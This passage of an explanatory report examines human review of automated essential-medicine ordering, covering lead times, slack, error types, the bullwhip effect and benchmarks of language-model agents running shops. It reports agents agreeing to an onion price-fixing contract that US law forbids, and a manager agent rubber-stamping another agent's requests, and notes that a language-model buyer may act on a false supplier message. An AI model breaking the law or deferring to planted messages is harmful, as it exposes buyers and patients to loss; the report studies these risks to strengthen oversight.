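# Human review of AI systems that place large orders for essential medicines

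## How does software order medicines, and where can a person step in?

In human review of automated medicine orders, a person approves, changes or rejects a purchase that software has proposed. Hospitals and health agencies use software to estimate how much of a medicine patients will need and to calculate how much to buy. Some systems only suggest an order. Others also fill in the purchase order and can send it to the supplier if the buyer lets them. A reviewer who reads the order first may catch a mistake, such as an extra zero in the quantity. But reading takes time, and the pharmacy's stock keeps shrinking while the order waits. Both risks grow with a large order, because a wrong order wastes more money and a late one leaves more patients without treatment.

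Delay matters so much here because the goods are essential medicines, which the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) defines as those that "satisfy the priority health care needs of a population". A working health system should have them available at all times, at prices people can afford. An expert committee selects them by weighing how common a disease is, how well a medicine works, how safe it is and what it costs compared with the alternatives. WHO published its first model list in 1977 and the current one, the 24th, in September 2025. Countries adapt it into their own lists.

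### Who buys, and how long they wait

*Decentralized Purchasing of Essential Medicines and Its Impact on Availability* (Nepomnyashchiy and Yadav, 2022), a review of how poorer countries supply their clinics, notes that large hospitals routinely contract with private wholesalers. Small public clinics more often depend on a national buyer. In Malawi that buyer is a central medical store, a government office that buys and distributes medicines, while in Kenya and Zambia it is a semi-independent agency. In Tanzania the government picks the distributors and negotiates terms, and facilities then order from those distributors.

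Pooled buyers combine the demand of many countries. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, runs one of the largest. According to Think Global Health, the Fund's ordering platform, Wambo, handles more than $1.7 billion a year in just over 2,000 purchase orders. The average order is therefore worth roughly $850,000. Governments can also use their own money to order through Wambo, under the Global Fund's *High-Level Process for Non-Grant Orders* (2026).

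Lead time, the time from sending an order to receiving the goods, varies widely between these buyers. A hospital whose wholesaler has the product in a nearby warehouse usually waits days. For pooled orders, the Global Fund's *Category and Product-level Procurement and Delivery Planning Guide* (2024) gives 170 to 280 days for most HIV and malaria medicines. The main HIV combination tablet takes 180 days, with 30 for administration, 60 for manufacture and 90 at sea. These figures include a month of paperwork because they start from the buyer's request, not the purchase order. The guide tells countries to add weeks if their own approvals are slow.

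A national agency that buys from factories abroad faces much the same manufacturing and shipping times, and must run a tender first if it has no contract. Nepomnyashchiy and Yadav cite research in which institutions buying for many countries got shorter delivery times than governments buying alone. Think Global Health reports that the share of delayed orders falls by 26% when a country moves all its orders into the Global Fund's pool, but the country must then order and commit its money earlier, when it knows less about what it will need.

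### One order, step by step

When a hospital pharmacy restocks an injectable antibiotic, it starts with records of what is on the shelf and what patients have used, and either can be wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Texas Children's cut pharmacy inventory costs* reports that technicians at Texas Children's, a hospital system in Houston, used to reorder based on what seemed to be missing from a bin. The hospital has since fitted its high-cost medicines with radio tags that report their location almost in real time. The tags improve the stock record but don't determine whether a person or software places the order.

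The next step is to forecast use, often by a very simple method. Most Chinese hospitals plan purchases from the previous month's consumption or wait for stock to hit a preset level, according to *Comparative performance of multiple predictive models constructed for budesonide nebulized formulation requirements*, a study of demand for one inhaled medicine. Past consumption is also the main guide in the hospitals covered by *Pharmacy inventory management practices and constraints in Asia-Pacific hospitals*, some of which still keep their records by hand. Machine-learning forecasts add other signals. In *Inside BD's plan to forecast hospital drug demand with AI* (Buntz, 2026), an executive at Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), which makes hospital dispensing cabinets, listed the kinds of patients being admitted, the season, and data from other hospitals where demand may rise first.

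A reorder rule turns the forecast into a proposed order. It commonly sets a reorder point, which is the stock level at which the software proposes an order, and a higher target level to which the order should refill the stock. The proposed quantity is the target minus both the stock on hand and the stock already on its way. Each order line lists a product and its quantity, and a purchase order may contain many lines.

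Next, a person or the software has to choose a supplier. Much of this choice is made long before the order. Nepomnyashchiy and Yadav divide medicine supply into nine steps, and five of them (studying the market, selecting products, forecasting, tendering, and agreeing prices and contracts) come before ordering. Ordering software therefore mostly works within limits people have already set. Some choice remains, however. In Bluesight's survey of American hospital pharmacy staff, *The State of Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (2026), 80% of respondents dealt with four or more trading partners.

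The buyer commits itself when the purchase order is issued. The Global Fund's *Pooled Procurement Mechanism* (2023), a set of operating procedures updated in November 2025, describes the steps involved. The grant holder, which is the organisation that runs the grant in a country, submits a request. A specialist in health products compares it with the approved plan, and a purchasing agent and the Fund's sourcing staff review it. The platform produces a price quotation, which the grant holder accepts or declines. The software then checks whether the budget covers the purchase. If it does, the software passes the purchase automatically; if not, a finance officer must review it. Once the platform issues the purchase order to the agent, the grant holder and the agent have a legally binding agreement.

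When a delivery arrives, staff confirm that the goods match the order. The recorded stock level then rises, and the next calculation starts from the new figure.

### Lead time, stock cover and slack

Slack is the time an order can wait for a reviewer before the delay itself causes a stockout. It equals stock cover minus lead time. Stock cover is how long the current stock will last at the expected rate of use.

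Suppose the hospital uses 100 vials of the antibiotic a day and the wholesaler delivers in 5 days. During those 5 days patients will use 500 vials. The pharmacy also keeps a safety stock of 400 vials, a reserve against late deliveries and sudden demand, so it sets the reorder point at 900. When stock falls to 900 and nothing is on its way:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock cover | 900 vials ÷ 100 a day | 9 days |
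| Slack | 9 days − 5 days of lead time | 4 days |
| Proposed order, with a target level of 3,000 | 3,000 − 900 | 2,100 vials |

The 4 days of slack are the safety stock, measured in time. A 2-day review uses half of the reserve that the pharmacy meant for other emergencies. The review doesn't cause a stockout by itself, but it leaves less protection if the delivery is late.

The estimate of slack is also only as accurate as the forecast behind it. If use rises by 20%, to 120 vials a day, the same 900 vials last seven and a half days and slack drops to two and a half days. The effect is far larger with a long lead time. A country with 210 days' cover of an HIV medicine and a 180-day wait appears to have 30 days of slack. If use rises by the same 20%, the stock lasts only 175 days and runs out 5 days before the shipment arrives, even if the country orders today. So even when the lead time is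 long, an order can already be late when the software proposes it, which leaves no slack for review.

### Predicting, allocating and buying

Reports about AI in medicine supply often do not distinguish between predicting shortages, dividing up stock the buyer already owns, and committing money to buy more.

A prediction is a number or a warning. For example, *The prediction of essential medicine demand using machine learning and traditional methods* (Biadigilign, Tagele and colleagues, 2026) used five years of data from Ethiopia's public supply service to compare methods of forecasting demand for ten essential medicines. A poor forecast in such a study does harm only when a buyer uses it to decide how much to order.

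Allocation starts from a fixed amount of stock. Penn Engineering's *Transforming Healthcare Logistics with Low-Cost AI* describes a system in Sierra Leone that forecasts what each clinic will need and then divides the limited national supply among them. Mexico plans a similar system for a larger public sector, which handles about 3 billion items a year. President Claudia Sheinbaum announced on 23 October 2026 that the AI system will track medicines, manage warehouses and plan delivery routes. It is also meant to anticipate each clinic's demand, and the government aims to start in January 2027. The problem she described is in distribution rather than purchasing. According to Vanguardia's *Sheinbaum alista sistema con IA para evitar desabasto de medicinas*, she conceded that some medicines the government has already bought do not reach clinics on time.

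A bad purchase is harder to undo than a bad allocation. If an allocation leaves one clinic short and another with too much, staff can often move the surplus by truck. A purchase that is far too large ties up money the buyer needed for other medicines, and the surplus may expire. Cancelling can also cost money, and the Global Fund's procedures have a separate category for cancellation costs. Success at allocation is therefore weak evidence about purchasing, where the software must also choose the total that an allocation tool is given.

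### Four places for a person

People shape an order well before software proposes it. For example, Radio Generation's *Kemsa shifts to hospital-based drug orders to reduce shortages* reports that Kenya's national medicines agency wants hospital pharmacists to supply information on medicine use and changing treatments when it prepares its purchasing plans. Once software has proposed an order, a person can step in at four places.

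| Form | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Reads the proposed order and releases, changes or rejects it | The order waits |
| Veto within a fixed window | Can stop the order until a deadline passes | The order goes out |
| Audit afterwards | Examines orders that have already gone out | Mistakes go unnoticed and may recur |
| Setting limits | Decides in advance which products, quantities, suppliers and sums the software may handle alone | The software goes on ordering within the old limits |

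Approval and veto differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond, though the buyer may see the same order and the same stop button on screen. If the reviewer is ill or overloaded, an approval system delays the order and may eventually cause a stockout, while a veto system lets a mistaken order through. The buyer has to decide which failure it would rather risk, and the answer may differ between a cheap antibiotic with two days of slack and a year's supply of a cancer drug.

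An audit takes place after the order is placed, so it adds no delay. If the wholesaler delivers the next morning, the audit comes too late to change that order, but it can help correct the forecast or the rule before the next one. If the factory needs two months to make the goods, an audit within the first week might still lead to a cancellation, at a cost.

Limits take the least work per order because one decision applies to thousands of purchases, but they catch only the kinds of error that somebody foresaw. The Global Fund's automatic budget check, for example, covers only money. A request for twice as many tablets as a country needs would pass if the budget had room, so the specialist who compares the request with the plan has to notice the error.

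In practice buyers combine the forms. A system might send small orders by itself and hold any order above an escalation threshold, such as a set value, until a reviewer decides. The Global Fund does something comparable when a price changes after approval. If the increase reaches $10,000 or 5% of the quotation, whichever is less, the grant holder must approve a new quotation. Below that, the grant holder receives an email about the change and the order proceeds. On an $850,000 order the $10,000 limit applies, so an increase of about 1.2% requires the grant holder's approval.

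The same controls appear in AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with several steps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists approval gates and permissions among the parts of the software that surrounds the model. A medicine buyer can therefore replace the forecasting model with a better one without changing the controls.

### What hospitals and agencies use in 2026

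Published accounts from 2026 often describe software that recommends medicine orders, but rarely software that places them unattended. Unattended ordering may be underreported, since a simple reorder rule needs no AI and hospitals have little reason to publish their settings.

The most detailed figures for hospitals come from Bluesight, which sells software to pharmacies and so has an interest in the results. It surveyed 437 American hospital pharmacy staff in January and February 2026. Nearly half (48.5%) used AI, most often to write internal messages, reports or presentations. Only 9% used it to manage shortages, and 69.7% of pharmacies still tracked shortages with spreadsheets or by hand. Fewer than one respondent in ten was a pharmacy buyer, so the survey reflects pharmacies in general better than it reflects purchasing. Its results are consistent with the American Society of Health-System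 Pharmacists' survey for 2024, which found the growth of AI and predictive analytics "slower than anticipated", according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Survey of Health-System Pharmacy Directors Has Mixed Message*.

Jeffery's *Automated Medication Ordering Using Medicines Dispensing Data and a Software Robot* describes a Danish pilot in which a program read one neurological ward's medication records each day and drafted an order in the pharmacy's purchasing system once use of a medicine passed a set threshold. The pilot covered fifteen medicines. The drafts did not always match what the ward had used, because of how staff documented doses, when the program extracted the data, and differences between versions of a product. A pharmacy technician remained in charge of the drafts, partly to comply with rules on good distribution practice. The pilot showed that the two computer systems could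 work together, but not that orders could be sent without a person checking them.

Suppliers of hospital technology promise more. In July 2026, BD's executive described demand forecasting largely as a direction for the company's platform, and said that near-term work focuses on live scores from devices already in hospitals and that BD's models operate within predefined bounds. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, promotes "autonomous" hospital supply rooms in which cameras monitor the shelves. *AI could make hospital inventory counting obsolete* (Gibson, 2026) says that AI in these rooms "prompts or initiates replenishment". If the AI only prompts replenishment, a person still decides whether to order, but that may not be true if the AI initiates it. Gartner is forecasting what hospitals should prepare for, which is not evidence that any hospital buys medicines this way now.

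Public agencies are working mainly on their forecasts. Zambia's agency has begun a single exercise to plan for the country's needs from 2026 to 2028. Mwanza's *ZAMMSA, Partners Begin Planning Zambia's 2026–2028 Health Commodity Needs* describes it as using predictive models. Kenya's agency has signed two-year framework contracts with suppliers and runs a digital system that shows staff what to stock and when to replenish it. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that the share of orders the agency could fill rose from about 40% in 2022 to over 90%, but the agency changed its contracts, stock policy and software in the same period, so it is unclear whether the software caused the increase.

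The widest survey of AI tools in this field is a July 2026 report by Salient Advisory, a consultancy, with funding from the Gates Foundation. It found at least 20 in use in African health supply chains. Launch Base Africa's *Donor-Backed AI Health Tools Proliferate Across Africa, but Sustainability Remains Elusive* (2026) reports that the providers supplied all the impact figures and nobody has checked them independently. Salient's director, Deji Ogunye, said that such results from a few deployments were not enough to justify adoption at scale (Gibson, *AI is strengthening African health supply chains*, 2026).

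Several of the headline results also concern tasks other than ordering. In Nigeria, software cut a logistics company's invoice-to-payment cycle from 13 days to 3, which speeds up paperwork after a purchase. In Kenya, a tool called SMArT supports about 1,000 health facilities. According to Techeconomy, it cut the time for procurement planning from two or three days to less than an hour per facility, though some reports describe this more loosely as cutting "procurement time" from days to an hour. Launch Base Africa reports that human involvement was essential to building trust in the tool.

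Ethiopia has the deployment closest to large-scale buying. The government requires public health facilities to submit their forecasts and purchasing commitments through a platform called ForLab Plus, which more than 5,700 facilities use. Its developer, Opian Technologies, says the platform saved $38 million in planned procurement. The public accounts credit this to better forecasts for each facility, and none describes the software as sending orders by itself. Because the $38 million is a reduction in planned purchases, it is a real saving only if facilities did not then run short. Testing that would require stockout records from before and after the platform was introduced, along with the baseline of supply costs that Salient urges governments to establish before they buy such a system.

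## How do automated medicine orders go wrong?

Ordering software can calculate correctly and still propose the wrong quantity if the stock and use records it relies on are wrong or incomplete. Orders can also cause a shortage when many hospitals each buy a sensible amount but the total exceeds what suppliers have. A reviewer with the right records can catch many bad individual orders, but it is much harder to see from inside one hospital that hundreds of buyers are together causing a shortage.

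### Errors in a single order

The earlier example of a hospital that uses 100 vials of an antibiotic a day and waits 5 days for delivery shows how large each error can get, but not how often hospitals make it.

A pharmacy's records show what patients received, which is less than they needed whenever the shelf was empty. Suppose the hospital runs out of the antibiotic for 12 days of a 30-day month. Patients still need 100 vials a day, but the pharmacy can dispense only 1,800 vials in the 18 days when it has stock. A simple forecast divides 1,800 by 30 and gets 60 a day. If the software sets its reorder point at 9 days' use and its target at 30 days' use, the mistake spreads to every later figure:

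| | Correct forecast | Forecast after the stockout |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated use | 100 a day | 60 a day |
| Reorder point | 900 vials | 540 vials |
| Target level | 3,000 vials | 1,800 vials |
| Proposed order | 2,100 vials | 1,260 vials |
| Slack on the screen | 4 days | 4 days |
| True slack | 4 days | 0.4 days |

The software calculates slack from the same wrong forecast, so the screen still shows 4 days. A reviewer who takes 2 days will leave the hospital without the antibiotic for more than a day and a half. That new stockout lowers the next month's recorded use, which can start the cycle again. Dividing recorded use by the 18 days with stock gives the correct daily use, unless patients put off treatment until the medicine came back. Doctors may also have switched patients to another antibiotic, in which case the software will probably order too much of the substitute.

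Missing clinic reports have a similar effect on a national buyer. For example, an agency might supply 1,000 clinics that each use 50 packs of a medicine a month. If 150 clinics send no report and the software counts them as zero, estimated use falls from 50,000 packs a month to 42,500. An order meant to last six months will then be 45,000 packs short, and with a lead time of 180 days, nobody may notice until half a year later. If the 150 clinics then send two months' figures at once, the software will record 57,500 packs, an apparent rise of about 35% even though actual use hasn't changed.

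Confusing vials with boxes can make an order far too large or too small. Suppose the hospital needs 2,100 vials, and the wholesaler sells them in boxes of ten. If the software sends "2,100" to a field that counts boxes, the hospital will receive 21,000 vials, enough for 210 days. If it sends "210" to a field that counts vials, the hospital will receive enough for about two days. Staff can also cause over-ordering if they record a delivery of 210 boxes as 210 vials, because the stock then appears low and the software orders again.

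The software duplicates an order when it has no record of stock already on its way. A day after the first order, the hospital holds 800 vials, and the software proposes another 2,200 because the open order is missing from its records. Each order looks ordinary, but together they bring in 43 days' supply.

Random variation can look like a surge in demand, especially for a medicine that few patients need. If a hospital treats 16 patients a week on average, and they fall ill independently of one another, chance alone will bring 20 or more, at least 25% above average, in nearly one week in five. Software that assumes demand will stay at that level will order too much, but the first week of a real outbreak can produce the same figure.

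The last error starts with a misleading message from outside the hospital. Someone posing as the wholesaler might write that the antibiotic will soon run short and offer three months' supply at a higher price. A genuine supplier might also exaggerate to win a sale. Older ordering software cannot read such messages, but a system built on a language model can and may act on them.

Whether a reviewer can spot these errors depends mostly on what the screen shows beside the proposed quantity:

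| Error | How the order looks | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockout counted as low demand | Small | Days out of stock, next to monthly use |
| Missing clinic reports | Slightly small | The number of clinics that reported |
| Boxes confused with vials | Ten times too large or too small | The quantity in days of use |
| Duplicate order | Normal | A list of open orders |
| Noise taken for a surge | Slightly large | A year of weekly figures, and news from the wards |
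| False supplier message | Often large and urgent | A call to the supplier on a known number |

A rule that holds only unusually large orders would miss the stockout error and the missing reports entirely, because both make the order smaller.

### Language-model agents that buy stock

A fixed reorder rule makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same records. An agent built on a language model can fail in more ways because it can also choose products, negotiate with suppliers and change its approach from day to day. Researchers have tested such agents on vending machines and small shops, where a bad order wastes money but doesn't leave patients without treatment.

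*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes one of the newest of these tests. One agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products. Orders took about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to refill a machine cost money. The simulator based demand on real sales records. As in the antibiotic example, the agent saw sales but not the customers who found a product out of stock.

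Five models each ran the business three times. They competed against a conventional inventory rule that estimated demand from the past 30 days, weighed the cost of lost sales against the cost of surplus, and subtracted stock already on order.

| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Conventional rule | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
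| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

Every run made money, but only one of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the simple rule, and it did so in all three of its runs. So the choice of model matters a great deal, and a buyer can't assume that a language model will do better than the rule it replaces.

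Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock of the five agents, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. A hospital that judged its ordering system only by expired medicines would have rated this agent the best. Distribution was part of the problem, since the warehouse often held products that the empty machines needed.

Individual runs contain recognisable ordering errors. Kimi K3 bought an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about five weeks, although some of them had no recorded sales in that time. The warehouse already held 2,158 units of one such product when the agent ordered 80 more. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse had, corrected itself when the system refused, and repeated the refused request five days later. A reviewer who corrects one order may therefore have to correct the next one too. Shi and colleagues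 present these cases as illustrations and did not count how often such errors occurred.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, with some dishonest or unreliable suppliers. Some quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to a deal, while others deliver late or go out of business. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the results with an average of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. According to Epoch AI's page tracking the scores, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. That estimate is for a good plan, not the results of actual players, but it suggests that the best agent still paid too much or sold too little.

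Older models did much worse. In one run of Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, announced that it had closed the business and then protested when the daily fees continued. GPT-5.1, a later model, paid a supplier before receiving an order specification and then found that the supplier had gone out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. These cases no longer show how capable current models are, but any agent that can pay a supplier on the basis of an email could still make GPT-5.1's mistake.

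Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real premises, including a café in Stockholm that opened in 2026, where an agent named Mona orders the supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of an order for 120 eggs, though the café had no stove, and another for 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to use in fresh sandwiches. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also reports orders for 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. 120 eggs is not an unusual quantity, and the baristas recognised the mistake only because they knew the kitchen. A pharmacist might likewise notice that a vaccine order is going to a clinic without a working refrigerator.

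The café's AI agent ordered far too much bread on some days and missed the bakery's deadline on others, which forced the staff to take sandwiches off the menu. *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café* reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed the limited amount of text the model can work with at once. Once an old order drops out of that text, the agent has no record of it and can easily place it again. A reliable list of open orders kept outside the model would prevent these duplicates better than a more careful model would.

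The company's shop in San Francisco has also lost money. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of a $100,000 budget remained after five months. We can learn little about ordering from that loss, because the shop spent about $20,000 on the AI itself and priced a $25 book at $48.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with a real office shop, included human approval in its design. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money even though, according to Willison's *Project Vend*, its instructions were to stock about 30 of each product and not order "excessively" more. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. The agent still had no access to a payment page, so it had to go to a person before every purchase.

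Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedure. Its staff made the agent check prices and delivery times with research tools before quoting them, and it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Adding a second agent as manager helped far less. The manager approved the first agent's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also supported a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. A medicine buyer who uses one copy of a model to check another's orders is likely to have the same problem.

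### Biases in the quantity itself

Some tests leave out the suppliers and the shop and measure only how much a model orders. They usually use the newsvendor problem, in which a buyer must choose a quantity before knowing demand. The buyer loses sales if the order is too small and is left with worthless stock if it is too large. The best quantity depends on how the cost of being one unit short compares with the cost of having one left over, so it often differs from average demand.

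People tend to order too close to average demand, which means they order too little when each sale is very profitable and too much when it is not. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models acting as inventory managers, describes this habit as starting from a convenient number, such as average or recent demand, and then adjusting it. Essential medicines resemble the high-profit case because running out usually does more harm than having some left over, so the bias would lead to orders that are too small.

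*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found the same bias in GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B over many rounds of the exercise. GPT-4 missed the best quantity by up to 70% more than people do, while GPT-4o came close to the best quantity. The models also adjusted their orders to recent demand more strongly than people do, which is how random variation gets treated as a surge. Supplying the correct formula did not remove the biases. All three models are several generations old, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The study is more useful as a test design, because a hospital could put its own system through the same exercise, using the costs of its own medicines, before letting it order.

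### The bullwhip effect

A small change in how much medicine patients use can cause large swings in orders to manufacturers. Supply researchers call this the bullwhip effect. It can happen without anyone making an error, even in a simple chain of one hospital, one wholesaler and one manufacturer.

Suppose patients use 3,000 vials a month, and the hospital, wholesaler, and manufacturer each keep a month's supply in reserve, based on the latest month's demand. Deliveries are immediate. In March, use rises by 10% to 3,300 and stays there. The hospital orders 3,300 vials to replace what patients used and another 300 to raise its reserve. The wholesaler receives an order for 3,600, replaces those vials, and adds 600 to its own reserve.

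| Vials | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients use | 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Hospital orders | 3,000 | 3,600 | 3,300 |
| Wholesaler orders | 3,000 | 4,200 | 3,000 |
| Manufacturer makes | 3,000 | 5,400 | 1,800 |

A 10% rise in use leads to an 80% rise in production. A month later, production falls to a third of that peak, although patients still need the same amount. A reviewer at the hospital would have correctly approved the March order. In a real supply chain, long lead times make the swings worse because buyers keep ordering before the first correction arrives.

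*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists four classic causes of swings in orders from earlier research: buyers rely on demand forecasts, save up their needs for one big order, stock up when prices dip, and ask for more than they need when they expect rationing. In a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue, summarised in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), letting every player see the others' stock reduced the swings but did not end them.

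Automated ordering can stabilize a supply chain as well as disrupt it. Long and colleagues had language models play the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and shipments take about two weeks. With good instructions, shared data and spending limits, agents running on the small model Qwen-3 4B had total costs up to 80% lower than teams of university students.

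The same agents could place quite different orders when they replayed the same game, which the average does not show. Among many earlier models, total costs varied between identical runs by 13% to 46% of the average. The differences grew from the retailer up to the factory and from week to week, even when customers bought the same amounts. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Combining several answers from the same model did not remove it, which suggests that the weakness lies in how the model orders and not just in random variation between answers.

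Further training on the game improved reliability most. A fixed budget for each agent also helped by blocking the very large orders that followed a stockout. A budget cap for medicines would need an exception, because a very large order may be the correct response to a real outbreak.

### Over-ordering when supplies run short

Rationing gives each buyer a reason to exaggerate its order. Suppose three hospitals each need 5,000 vials, but the supplier has only 9,000 and divides them in proportion to the orders. If all three order what they need, each gets 3,000. If one orders 10,000, it gets 4,500 and the others get 2,250 each. If all three order 10,000, each gets 3,000 again, but the supplier now has orders for 30,000 vials when patients need 15,000. An AI system that learned from past deliveries could learn to inflate its orders without anyone intending it.

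Hoarding is common among people. In a 2018 survey of pharmacists, 81.3% reported it. That figure doesn't show how much extra anyone bought or whether patients elsewhere went without. The best evidence on both comes from American sales records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Stockpiling at the Onset of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Park, Carson and colleagues, 2024) concluded that hospitals stockpiled the medicines they expected to need for COVID-19 patients. The detailed figures come from a preprint of the same study, *Stockpiling Medicines at the Onset of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Park, Tucker and colleagues), which covers monthly national sales to hospitals, clinics, federal facilities and long-term care homes from January 2018 to September 2020. The researchers compared 56 medicines used for COVID-19 patients in hospital with 58 similar medicines that were not. Sales of the two groups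 had followed parallel trends before the pandemic, so the researchers used the second group to estimate what sales of the first would have been without COVID-19.

Sales of the comparison medicines fell by about 14% as hospitals postponed other care. Purchases for COVID-19 treatment equalled 35.7% of normal monthly sales in March 2020 and 38.9% in April. The researchers found no clear extra purchases from May onwards, although the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital later rose again, so the buying came before much of the need.

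The same rise in April and fall in May appeared in 37 medicines that never went into shortage, which suggests that hospitals didn't stop buying in May simply because suppliers had run out. April sales of these medicines were about 1.5 times what the comparison group's trend would predict. For 11 medicines whose shortages began during the pandemic, they were about 2.4 times the predicted level, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recorded demand as the cause of those shortages. Prices barely changed overall, so buyers who stocked up to avoid a price rise mostly gained nothing.

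The Drug Enforcement Administration limits how much of certain painkillers, such as morphine and fentanyl, manufacturers can make and hospitals can buy. Extra sales of these drugs continued every month from March to September instead of being concentrated in the spring. The limits may not fully explain this pattern, because most of these drugs were already in short supply.

National monthly data can't show which hospitals overbought. A hospital that stocked up in March made a good decision if it used the medicine to treat a wave of patients in June, but Park and colleagues could not track individual hospitals' stock. Their evidence is also limited to human buyers, but it shows that something like the three-hospital example can happen with essential medicines nationally within two months.

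It is uncertain how much warning buyers earlier would help. In February 2020 the FDA announced that one medicine was short because of COVID-19 but refused to name it, and Park and colleagues report that the secrecy itself frightened buyers. However, Hotkar (2026) found in *What If Early Warnings Make Lifesaving Drug Supplies Scarce?* that although disclosing a disruption can lead manufacturers to invest in more capacity, they often wait to see how the market responds before producing. Shortages may then become shorter but more frequent, which would give a hospital's ordering software more warnings to interpret and more chances to overbuy.

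### When many systems make the same mistake

Ordering errors at different hospitals add up if they are shared, but partly cancel out if they are independent, because some hospitals buy too much while others buy too little. Suppose 100 hospitals each need 3,000 vials a month, and each hospital's order is typically off by 300 vials (the standard deviation, σ). If any two hospitals' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the total for *n* hospitals is σ × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)).

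| Correlation between hospitals | Typical error in the total | Share of the 300,000 vials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 vials | 1% |
| 0.1 | about 9,900 vials | 3.3% |
| 1 | 30,000 vials | 10% |

Even a weak correlation between hospitals' errors more than triples the overall error, although each hospital's own orders are no less accurate. Adding hospitals then reduces the error only slightly, because the shared part does not cancel out.

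Ordering systems could err together if hospitals buy software from the same company and leave its default settings alone, or if different products run on the same language model. They could also err together if they draw on the same public shortage list or news report and recalculate the same night, whereas human buyers would react over days. Differences between models offer some protection, but perhaps not much, since the three models that Liu and colleagues tested came from two companies and all showed the same ordering bias.

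A hundred hospitals using the same model would not necessarily place the same order, because the agents in the Beer Game often made different decisions from one run to the next. But if the hospitals' orders share a bias, such as a tendency to order too much, that bias would remain in the total even though individual orders vary.

Neither the shop tests nor Park and colleagues' sales data measure this correlation for AI systems that buy medicines. Researchers could measure it fairly cheaply by sending an identical shortage notice to test copies of the ordering systems at many hospitals, recording how far each order departs from what that hospital later needed, and calculating the correlation. Until someone does this, a buyer can't tell from its own system's good record how the system would behave if every hospital used it.

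### What distributors can see

When many hospitals make the same ordering error, it looks prudent at each one. In March 2020, with a pandemic approaching, a reviewer had good reason to approve a proposal to buy a third more sedatives than usual. To judge whether that order would help cause a shortage, the reviewer would have needed to know what other hospitals were ordering, how many patients they had, and how much the manufacturers could supply.

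Distributors see more of this because they receive orders from many hospitals. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, their American trade body, describes how they respond in *Understanding Demand-Driven Drug Shortages* (2025). During the pandemic, distributors voluntarily shared data with the government through a system called the Supply Chain Control Tower. The Alliance says such partnerships could give early warning of a surge, which matters because the FDA receives no notice when demand suddenly rises. Even with this wider view, distributors can underestimate demand. They prepared for high demand for the flu medicine Tamiflu in the winter of 2022, but actual demand exceeded their highest projection.

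When a medicine is in short supply or close to it, a distributor may put it on allocation, which means limiting how much each customer can buy. The Alliance presents this as a way to make the available supply meet customers' needs but does not explain how distributors set the shares. If shares are proportional to current orders, a customer can get more by exaggerating its order, as with the three hospitals. Basing shares on past purchases removes that incentive but can leave a hospital with too little when it has a sudden wave of patients. Park and colleagues note that the allocation policies in force in early 2020 did not account for such surges. A hospital that expects rationing could also overbuy beforehand to build up its purchase history.

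Allocation then affects the next automated order. If a hospital orders 3,000 vials and receives 1,800, its software needs to record both numbers. A forecast based only on the 1,800 would count the distributor's limit as a fall in patients' needs, the same error that a stockout can cause. If the software instead reorders the missing 1,200 every night while the earlier requests remain open, the distributor will receive a surge of orders that doesn't reflect patients' needs.

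## Do human reviewers improve the orders?

Reviewers tend to improve orders when they know a specific fact that the software lacks, such as a lost shipment, and to make them worse when they adjust numbers out of habit or react to random variation. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing medicine orders sent after review with similar orders sent without it. The closest evidence from medicines comes from Sierra Leone's national distribution system and a drug company's sales forecasts. The rest comes from studies of car parts, groceries and a classroom game about stocking clothes.

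### Dividing up medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, and its National Medical Supplies Agency sends them to clinics once a quarter. International organisations donate much of the supply, so the agency can't simply order more when a clinic runs short. Until 2023 the agency used an Excel tool to divide the stock among 16 districts, and each district divided its share among its clinics. District managers made large changes to the tool's figures because they didn't believe the figures matched what clinics needed.

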